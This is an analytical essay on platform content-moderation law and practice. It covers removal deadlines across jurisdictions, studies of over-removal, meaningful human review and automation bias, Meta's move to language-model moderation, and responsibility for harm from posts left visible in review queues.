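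| IT Rules, intimate images (India, in force) | Nudity, sexual content and impersonation, including faked images | A complaint | 2 hours | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires less of a reviewer than the German law did, although its one-hour limit looks the strictest. An authority has already decided that the post is terrorist content, and its order must give reasons and the exact web address. If the order has obvious errors or lacks necessary information, the platform can ask for clarification, and the hour starts only when the answer arrives. A platform that has never received an order from that authority normally gets 12 hours' warning.

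The one-hour deadline gives the platform almost no time to challenge a bad order. The regulation exempts journalism, art and research, but if an authority mistakes a news report for propaganda, the platform must still remove it within the hour. When the order comes from another country, the authority where the platform is based can examine it within 72 hours. If that authority finds a serious or manifest breach, the platform must restore the post, but by then most of a news report's audience has usually gone.

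The US law leaves the judgement to the platform. Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a removal request must include a signature, information that helps the platform find the image, and a statement of good-faith belief that it was published without consent. A reviewer can check these formalities quickly but usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. A longer deadline would help only if the platform used the extra time to ask the person who posted the image, which the Act doesn't require. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing platforms' duties under the Act on 19 May 2026, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

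India cut its limits most sharply. The changes took effect on 20 February 2026, according to an unofficial copy of a ministry FAQ, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*. The limit for obeying court and government orders fell from 36 hours to three, and for complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. Platforms must also settle certain other removal complaints within 36 hours instead of 72, and general complaints within seven days instead of 15.

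### The time before anyone complains

These deadlines don't limit how long a post can stay up before somebody notices it. If a post has been up for ten days when the first report arrives, cutting the response time from 24 hours to one shortens its total time online by only about 9 percent. Facebook removed the Christchurch recording minutes after the police called, which would have met any of these limits, but copies were already spreading.

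For this reason, Truong and colleagues conclude that the effect of tight deadlines on the spread of illegal content is "inherently limited". Most platforms already reported a median response time of under 24 hours, so a 24-hour limit would mainly speed up the slower cases. Stricter limits could still make a large difference for posts that people report early. In late 2025, for example, TikTok's median response time for reports of illegal hate speech was just over three hours, so more than half of its responses would have missed a three-hour limit.

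Before the one-hour deadline for a removal order begins, an authority has to find the post, assess it, write its reasons and avoid interfering with police investigations. In the Netherlands, platforms met the deadline for almost all of about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and the main problem was the time officials needed beforehand. The European criminal law journal eucrim says the one-hour limit is based on the idea that terrorist content is most harmful in its first hours. If so, much of the harm may occur before the order is issued.

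Some of these laws also cover posts that nobody has reported, mainly copies of material already found unlawful. The US Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, and India requires large platforms to block them automatically. The EU regulation lets an authority require protective measures from a platform that has, for instance, received two final removal orders in a year. The platform chooses the measures, such as more staff or an easier way for users to report posts, and doesn't have to use automated tools. Unlike blocking copies, these measures can shorten the wait for new material.

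### Do deadlines make platforms remove too much?

Critics argue that a platform facing a deadline will remove lawful posts because it risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful post up but pays little for taking a lawful one down. Let p be the chance that a post is unlawful, F the expected penalty for leaving up an unlawful post and K what it costs the platform to remove a lawful one. A platform that considers only its own costs will remove the post if

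p > K/(K + F)

Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $5 in lost goodwill. If the FTC imposed its maximum penalty for one in every 1,000 unlawful images that platforms failed to remove, the expected penalty per image, F, would be about $53, and the platform would remove any reported image with more than a 9 percent chance of being unlawful. If the FTC penalised only one in 100,000, the platform would remove only images with more than a 90 percent chance of being unlawful. A high maximum penalty therefore creates little pressure to remove images if the FTC rarely imposes it.

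The deadline can force the platform to act while it is still unsure. With another day, a reviewer might establish that a quotation was genuine or that an image came from a film, which would remove most of the doubt. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to investigate.

NetzDG fits this argument less well than its critics suggest. The German law set fines for failures such as lacking a proper complaints procedure or not correcting faults in it. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a group that campaigns for free expression, notes that only systematic failure to remove posts properly could bring a penalty, and that Facebook was fined for making its complaint form too hard to find. An authority also had to obtain a court ruling that a post was unlawful before it could base a fine on the post's illegality. The expected penalty for one wrong decision was therefore small. But the law set no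 fine for removing lawful posts, so a cautious company still had more reason to remove a doubtful post than to keep it.

The US Act creates a stronger incentive to remove images, because penalties apply to each violation and a platform isn't liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image is lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" suspected deepfakes after a valid request unless they are clearly lawful. This advice shows how lawyers read the incentive, but not how often platforms remove lawful images. The immunity covers only removals based on facts from which unlawful publication is "apparent", so a platform that removed everything on request without looking at it might not qualify.

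With EU removal orders, a wrongful removal is more likely to begin with the authority than with the platform. The regulation also requires governments to ensure that penalties don't encourage the removal of other material. But authorities can get posts removed through referrals, which ask a platform to act without ordering it to. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) reports that German removal orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because platforms removed more content after referrals. A referral doesn't limit the review to one hour, but it also gives the post's author no order to challenge in court.

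Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that the moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Its findings are based on research and expert interviews and cover moderation by authorities and platforms in general, so they don't show how much of the problem the one-hour limit causes. The European Commission is evaluating the regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) lists a revision as under deliberation.

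### Why France's deadlines failed

France tried to introduce similar deadlines with the Avia law, including a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal content. In 2020 the Constitutional Council struck the deadlines down as a violation of freedom of expression. According to Truong and colleagues, the Council reasoned that a post's illegality is often not obvious and is for the competent authorities to assess. The deadline was too short for a platform to wait for a judge's decision, so the platform would have had to settle the legal question itself.

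The first part of this reasoning applies less strongly to the EU's one-hour rule, because under that rule an authority assesses the post before the platform has to act. The second part still applies, since no platform can get a court decision within an hour. The ruling is therefore clearer support for having someone other than the platform decide the legal question than for any particular deadline.

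### The study of deleted comments

Opponents of deadlines often cite *Preventing torrents of hate or stifling free expression online?*, a 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech. The study collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in June and July 2023 and recorded which ones disappeared. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the comments that disappeared were legal, according to the figures that Truong and colleagues reproduce.

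| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The main flaw is that the study couldn't tell whether the platform, the commenter or the owner of the page had deleted a comment. Suppose 1,000 comments disappear, of which the platform removes 60, all illegal, and commenters delete the other 940, all legal. Then 94 percent of the deleted comments are legal, close to the Swedish figures, although the platform hasn't made a single mistake. Platforms can also remove legal comments for breaking their own rules, such as those against spam, which has nothing to do with a legal deadline.

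Comparing the countries is more useful because Germany still had NetzDG at the time, while France and Sweden had no similar general deadline. The legal share was highest in Germany on both platforms, as the critics would predict. But on Facebook, legal comments disappeared about twice as often in France as in Germany, while on YouTube they disappeared most often in Germany. Differences between the pages or their users could explain these mixed results, so the study does not show whether the German deadlines had an effect.

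### The case for deadlines

Defenders of deadlines reply that slow removal also suppresses speech. The German government (2020) argued that criminal hate speech intimidates people into withdrawing from online debate, and that much of it targets women and minorities. On this view, counting wrongly removed posts measures only part of the lost speech, because nobody can count the posts that intimidated users never wrote. The government concluded that NetzDG had "generally proven itself".

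This is a good reason to remove threats and incitement quickly, but it doesn't show that a fixed deadline works better than the DSA's flexible standard. TikTok achieved its three-hour median under the flexible standard. However, a fixed deadline gives victims something definite to enforce, while "timely" leaves room for argument about every delay. The case for a fixed deadline is strongest for intimate images, because each hour can bring new copies and the public rarely loses anything of value if the platform removes a lawful image by mistake.

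Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obvious cases and show doubtful posts to fewer people until somebody has reviewed them properly. A law could allow this by applying the short deadline to a temporary restriction and giving reviewers longer for the final decision. The person who wrote the post would still lose viewers during the wait, but the platform wouldn't have to remove the post permanently based on a hurried guess.

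### India since February 2026

Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Government agencies sent a total of about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms between March and July, or nearly 2,000 a day.

The three-hour limit probably explains little of this increase. The same amendments require large platforms to block exact copies of material they have already removed under official orders, and Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical content. The totals also do not show how many of the posts were lawful. But the deadline and the blocking requirement together give a mistaken order much more effect, because a platform has three hours to question it and software then blocks every exact copy.

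Two lawsuits in the Delhi High Court challenge this system. The legal news outlet LiveLaw sued after Meta restricted three of its Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Two disappeared within 15 minutes of upload, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026). That speed suggests that matching software removed them, rather than a reviewer working to a deadline. The social media head of the opposition Congress party's youth wing filed the other case, alleging that Meta's systems suppress lawful posts that name or show the party's leader Rahul Gandhi. The court is due to hear both cases on 18 January 2027.

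Other courts have already ruled on the orders. In September 2025, when the limit was still 36 hours, the Karnataka High Court upheld the rule behind them as a valid duty of care, according to Mondaq's *Due Diligence Over Due Process*. On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside an order that had blocked a news company's Facebook page since August. The Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that the police officer who issued it was below the required rank. A reviewer could have spotted that by reading the order, even within three hours, but the page stayed blocked for more than six weeks. The court also held that the user must receive a copy of such an order at the same time as the platform, which would give someone with a reason to object the chance to check it.

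## When a moderation decision counts as a human one

A platform can involve a person in a moderation decision and still leave the decision to software. If reviewers remove every post with a classifier score above 0.9, the score determines the outcome, even though a person carries out each removal. A decision is a human one in a fuller sense only if the post gets a meaningful review, in which a person considers it with the information, time and authority to overturn the software's output.

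### What makes a review meaningful

Information means the post and whatever context determines whether it breaks the rule. For a nude photograph, the picture may be enough. For the speech in Pakistan's parliament, a reviewer also needed to know who was speaking and that a news outlet was reporting it. The reviewer needs enough time to take that context in. Authority means the reviewer's verdict takes effect and disagreeing with the software doesn't count against the reviewer. A review must also be independent of the software's score, because a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may still adopt the software's answer just because it was on the screen first.

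Outsiders can't easily tell whether a platform meets these conditions, and the share of flags that reviewers overturn is a poor guide. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, of which 950 are harmful and 50 are harmless. A careful reviewer might clear 40 of the harmless posts and wrongly clear 10 harmful ones. A second reviewer might read none of the posts and clear 50 at random to look diligent. Both overturn 5 percent of the flags, but the second clears only two or three harmless posts. A platform could tell them apart by adding deliberately wrong flags to the queue and counting how many each reviewer reverses.

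People also oversee moderation systems without reviewing posts. They set thresholds, check samples of decisions and switch off classifiers that go wrong. An expert group that advised the European Commission used "human-on-the-loop" for people who monitor a running system and can step in, and "human-in-command" for those who decide whether and how to use it. After the Christchurch attack, people at YouTube chose to remove every video the company's software flagged, without anyone reviewing the individual videos first.

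Whether human oversight is enough depends on its purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2022), in *Humans in the Loop*, list purposes that include correcting errors, stopping a failing system, giving reasons for decisions and protecting the dignity of the people involved. An engineer can stop a failing classifier without reading any posts, but someone usually has to look at a post to correct a mistake about it.

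### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A post is usually its author's personal data, and a platform that removes it is enforcing a contract with the author, so there is a good argument that Article 22 covers moderation. However, a brief loss of reach for one post may be too trivial to count.

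In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a person has to contribute to a decision for it to count as human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score to the woman, and the lender couldn't have explained it.

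By the same reasoning, a classifier score could be the real decision on a post if it plays a determining role and the reviewer adds nothing. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities supports this view, since it requires a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. But the SCHUFA case concerned credit, and applying it to moderation requires some care. Reviewers who check every post properly will also agree with accurate software most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the score determined the outcome.

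The DSA's requirement for human involvement applies at the complaint stage. Users can contest a restriction free of charge for at least six months. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software rejected an appeal with no person involved, although EU users were already entitled to have qualified staff supervise such decisions.

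The word "supervision" leaves room for disagreement. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argued in 2024 that Article 20(6) calls for knowledgeable staff who oversee the whole complaints system and improve its software, rather than for large numbers of reviewers. Their reading would make better use of scarce expertise. But it fits the second half of the rule less well, because when software rejects a complaint by itself, the decision is solely automated, however well someone supervises the system.

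Neither the GDPR nor the DSA requires a person to review every removal. Article 22 of the GDPR permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the DSA is plausibly such a law. The DSA requires platforms to tell users when they used automation to find a post or decide on it, and it lets users complain. The disclosure rule would make little sense if automated removal were illegal. A duty to review every removal would also have meant a person checking every copy of the Christchurch video that Facebook blocked.

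Posts often reveal their author's politics, religion or health. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. A platform could probably show such an interest more easily when removing terrorist propaganda than when enforcing its own rule against nudity.

Two narrower laws go further than the DSA. The Copyright Directive requires human review when users complain about blocked or removed uploads. The regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight and verification when a platform uses automated tools as a protective measure. The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which don't include content moderation.

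### Seconds per post and a score on the screen

Platforms hire much of their review staff through contractors in lower-wage countries. According to earlier research summarised by Blackwell (2025) in *Content Moderation Futures*, a typical reviewer handles hundreds of items a day, decides each in seconds and has to memorise complicated rules that change often, for low pay and with constant exposure to disturbing material. Blackwell also held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. She concludes that exploitative labour practices and too little investment in safety are among the reasons platforms fail to moderate consistently and in context.

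A reviewer who handles 400 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds for each. That is plenty for most nude photographs, but not enough to watch the ten minutes of speech that the Pakistani outlet posted. Whether a reviewer working at this pace can give a post a meaningful review therefore depends on the post.

A visible score creates a separate problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In one of the clearest experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it wasn't. For very experienced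 radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

Software can also make people overlook what it misses. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

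*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, so the results above don't show that people trust computers more than they trust each other. But participants may have followed both kinds of prediction too readily. If so, a moderator who sees a colleague's verdict first has much the same problem as one who sees a score.

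*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professional moderators work faster when they see explanations of why software flagged a post as hateful. Structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4 percent. General explanations didn't change their speed, and moderators often ignored them. This suggests that professionals don't absorb everything on the screen, but the experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show how often they would accept a wrong flag.

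One remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has decided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar methods on 199 people doing a nutrition task with AI advice. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A platform loses little by hiding the score, because software can still use it to order the queue. But the reviewer still knows that something flagged the post, which is itself a hint. If most flags in a queue are wrong, as with Gillespie's nudity detector, reviewers may instead get into the habit of clearing nearly everything.

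### One judgement copied to thousands of posts

When a reviewer bans an image and matching software removes every copy, one person's decision can affect thousands of posts. Whether it counts as a human decision on each post depends on whether context matters under the rule. Facebook banned all footage of the Christchurch attack regardless of context, so a reviewer who confirmed that a file showed the attack had already considered everything relevant to later copies, as long as the software matched them correctly.

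Many rules depend on who is posting and why. The person who added a hostage video to Meta's matching bank couldn't have considered a later post by the hostage's family. Removing the family's post is an automated decision that relies on a human judgement about a different post.

A platform could limit the copying by recording what each judgement covers, for instance the file in any context or only the file without commentary. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) proposed something similar for classifiers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. People choose in advance which cases to trust the model with, such as posts containing a particular word, and the model decides only those. The rest go to a person or another model. This gives the human judgement a definite scope, but people are still overseeing a system, since nobody looks at the individual posts the model decides.

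A judgement that software will copy therefore deserves more care than one about a single post. If two reviewers each wrongly condemn one harmless image in 20, and their errors are independent, both will condemn the same harmless image one time in 400. In practice they would often misread the same images, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, a second review before the image enters the bank takes only one extra decision, while correcting a mistake afterwards may take hundreds of appeals.

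### Reports that nobody reaches

In March 2020 Facebook warned that it was short of reviewers and that some reported posts wouldn't get a human review. Three years later, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that the company still wasn't fully reviewing everything users flagged.

If a platform automatically closes a report that no reviewer has reached, the post stays up without any person having judged it. Software may not have judged it either, beyond ranking it too low to be worth a reviewer's time. People chose the closing rule and the number of reviewers, but that is only general oversight. The user who sent the report may still assume that somebody looked at the post and found it acceptable.

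Automatic closures can also distort a platform's statistics. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, reviewers reach 600 of them and find 150 violations, and the other 400 reports lapse. If the platform counts the lapsed reports as "no violation", 15 percent of all reports appear justified, compared with 25 percent of those that somebody read. If the unread reports were justified at the same rate as the read ones, 100 harmful posts stayed up. The real number would probably be lower, because a queue ranked by likely harm leaves mostly milder cases at the bottom.

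The DSA gives some protection against this. Platforms must decide on notices of illegal content in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, tell the sender the outcome and disclose any use of automation. Closing a notice because a timer ran out is hard to reconcile with that duty. The sender can also complain, and Article 20(6) then requires qualified staff to be involved. The duty on notices covers only content that the sender considers illegal, so someone who reports a post for breaking the platform's own rules has weaker protection.

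### Language models in the reviewer's place

A large language model can read a rule, a post and the surrounding conversation, and can overrule a classifier without seeing its score. It may have more information and time per post than a hurried contractor. Its decision still isn't a human one, however accurate. This matters because accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. EU law requires staff involvement in complaints, and a person outside the system may notice a mistake that the model shares with the tests used to approve it.

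Meta is moving much of its review work to large language models. In May 2025 the company said it was relying more on AI to enforce its rules (WYSU, 2025). It claimed that language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas, and it was using them to screen out posts that were unlikely to break a rule. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years" and depend less on outside contractors. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

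In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all of the company's tests. People would still write the rules, train and check the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

By June the change was ahead of that timetable. The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The half includes only work that would otherwise have gone to a person, not posts that software already handled alone.

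Other accounts of the same news differ on when this happened and who said so. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement to 2025, while iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026. iFeng attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter and adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios and attributes the figure to the company. Hutchinson's headline also makes a broader claim than the other accounts, which apply the figure to review work on some types of content rather than to staff.

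None of the main figures comes from an independent audit.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Half of human review requests moved to language models | The Financial Times' unnamed sources, according to iFeng; Meta, according to Hutchinson |
| 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations found | Meta's internal tests |
| More than twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Meta's early tests |
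| 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | Meta's early tests |

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published accounts of the 13 and 10 percent figures don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers supplied the correct answers for the tests, the 13 percent means the models agreed with them more often than ordinary reviewers did. That would be a real improvement on reviewers who spend a few seconds on each post, but it wouldn't show that the models do better than people who have enough time and context.

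On 25 November 2026 The Guardian published objections from Meta employees, who spoke anonymously. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the moderation systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake, even for people with contacts inside the company. They described "skeleton teams", some of which have two-thirds or half of their former staff, according to Harrison Dupré. Infobae says some shrank to half or a third.

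Sources had already complained to the Financial Times in June that the rollout was hasty and had too few measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism and says users can appeal.

Meta's average and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 10 percent of posts in every language, and nine posts in ten are in English. If a model lowers the error rate to 7.5 percent in English but raises it to 19.5 percent in other languages, the overall rate falls 13 percent, to 8.7 percent, while speakers of the other languages see almost twice as many mistakes. A model that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision also makes about as many mistakes in total as before if it makes 15 percent more decisions.

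There is little evidence from outside the company to settle the matter. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. These are only the incidents the group managed to document, and they don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. Across all the platforms it covers, the group found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of the replies.

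The change also makes the remaining reviewers' work harder. Suppose a team handles 50 easy posts at 20 seconds each and 50 difficult ones at 100 seconds each, which takes 100 minutes. If a model takes over the easy half, the difficult posts still take 83 minutes. If the company then halves the team because there are half as many posts, reviewers have only 60 seconds for each post that needs 100. Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the difficult parts and less practice.

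Selective sampling is also a longer-term risk for the models. According to heise online, Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If human decisions increasingly come only from appeals against removals, later models will get few labels for harmful posts that earlier models left up.

Meta has misjudged AI's readiness to replace staff before. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a Reuters investigation into a plan to give AI agents much of employees' work. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part when the technology didn't perform as expected. The plan covered the whole company, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

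### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Yet the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a person involved seems to answer the objections. Oversight then gives false reassurance and can shift blame onto the people who review the output.

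Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification.

The same objection applies to Meta's assurance that people "remain at the center" of its approach. The company lists important jobs for them, but none requires a person to review an ordinary removal.

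The evidence for Green's first premise is mixed, which gives his critics one reply. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This counts against having a person review every decision, but suggests that reviewers are worth having for posts whose context they understand better than the software does.

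Appeals provide a better reply, because the person who posted can explain what the software missed and the reviewer doesn't have to spot the mistake unaided. Nearly everyone who appealed over the Colombian police cartoon won. The reply works only if the reviewer reads the explanation and has time to consider it, and it doesn't help people who never appeal.

A government agency can often keep making a decision without an algorithm, but a large platform can't moderate without software. Dropping the requirement for human review would therefore leave the software in place and remove the person users can appeal to. Green proposes requiring proof that the oversight works, which is reasonable to ask of a platform and doesn't require dropping human review.

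The Oversight Board's co-chairs want something close to Green's external check. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome Meta's new models because they could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. The co-chairs also ask for regular audits of actual performance, published test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and independent oversight whether people or AI moderate. The Board has an interest in this, because it offers to do the assessing itself. In June 2026 it also called for more effective appeals over disabled accounts, with human review of difficult cases.

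Neither request alone would show whether the people who decide appeals do more than confirm the model's decision. Meta could test this by adding removals it knows were wrong to the appeals and publishing how many its reviewers reverse in each language.

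## Who is responsible for harm done before a person decides

Suppose a user posts a man's home address and urges readers to go there and beat him up. Within seconds a classifier gives the post a score of 0.7 for incitement to violence. The platform's software removes posts only at 0.9 or above, so it sends this one to the review queue and leaves it visible. Ten hours later, a reader goes to the address and assaults the man. A reviewer opens the post at hour 30 and removes it within a minute.

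The attacker is responsible for the assault, and the user who called for it shares that responsibility. It is harder to say who, if anyone, is responsible for the platform keeping the post visible for ten hours after its own software had flagged it. If the attacker first saw the post at hour 9 and couldn't have found the address elsewhere, removing or hiding the post before then would have prevented the assault.

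### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which somebody seemingly ought to answer, but for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility. The argument that the platform's part in the assault falls into such a gap goes as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew what was causing it and could control it.
2. The designers of the classifier didn't know about this post.
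3. The reviewer had no control over the post before receiving it.
4. Software can't be responsible for anything.
5. So nobody at the platform is responsible for the harm at hour 10.

The argument goes back to Matthias (2004), who held in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, this usually means that the operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

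Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that people would have to find a moral and legal way to deal with harms that nobody could control.

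In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias says nobody is responsible for the loss. The reviewer who opens the post at hour 30 is in a position similar to the technician's, since the damage is done before either can react. But a platform can shorten its review queue by hiring more people, whereas nobody can make radio signals travel faster.

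The invented case also differs from Matthias's examples of learning machines, because the software worked as its operators intended. It flagged a dangerous post, sent it to the queue and left it visible, as the platform's settings required. On Matthias's account of ordinary machines, the platform would then be responsible as the operator. His argument would fit better if the classifier had learned some strange association and given the post a score of 0.1.

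### Whether anyone had to know about this post

Nobody at the platform knew about the post before hour 30, but people can be responsible for a harm without knowing the details in advance. For example, a haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes is responsible if the brakes fail and a lorry hits a pedestrian, even though the company didn't know who would be hit.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses two conditions close to Matthias's. A person is responsible for an outcome if their action or omission helped cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse, though, if it was deliberate or negligent. Executives cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

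If 2,000 posts like this one wait ten hours or more each month, and one in 1,000 leads to an attack, the platform can expect about two attacks a month. Its managers can find out how long flagged threats stay visible, and they can realise without exact figures that some readers may act on them, even though they can't say which posts will lead to an attack.

Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He accepts that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but says this doesn't answer the question of responsibility because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. He is right that it is no guarantee, but people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't tell whether it will lead to harm.

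The footnote does point to a real limit. Road planners know that some people will die on a new motorway, and nobody blames them for every death. Knowing the odds makes someone responsible for how they handle a risk, but they are at fault only if they handle it badly. If the classifier's scores are accurate, 70 percent of posts with a score of 0.7 break the rule. Under the rule for choosing a default state, leaving these posts visible is right only if wrongly hiding a post for an hour does more than 2.3 times as much harm as leaving up a real call to violence for an hour. That claim would be hard to defend for posts that give someone's home address.

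The designers have a better excuse than the managers because their classifier gave a useful warning within seconds, and other people decided how the platform would respond. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also note that blaming developers is more controversial than blaming managers, because developers have less power over such decisions. The designers would share the blame if, for example, they had concealed test results showing that real threats often scored only 0.7.

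### The reviewer and the software

A reviewer can't remove a post that the system hasn't shown them, and on most platforms reviewers don't choose what to open next. Their responsibility starts when the post reaches them, and it also depends on whether the platform gives them the conditions for a meaningful review.

It is also reasonable to say that software can't be responsible, because it can't understand an accusation or make amends, but this doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that it still obscures who should answer for a harm. A spokesperson who said that "the algorithm" had failed to stop the assault would also be factually wrong, since the algorithm had flagged the post.

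Even if the designers, the reviewer and the software are not responsible, it does not follow that nobody is, because the argument leaves out the managers.

### What the managers controlled

At least four management decisions kept the post visible until hour 10, and a different choice on any one of them could have prevented the assault.

| Decision | In the invented case | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
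| Removal threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | Software removes the post within seconds |
| Default state | Visible during the wait | Hidden during the wait | Nobody sees the post after the first few seconds |
| Staffing | Flagged posts wait 30 hours | Flagged posts wait less than nine hours | A reviewer removes the post in time |
| Order of the queue | Oldest post first | Threats that include an address first | A reviewer probably removes the post in time |

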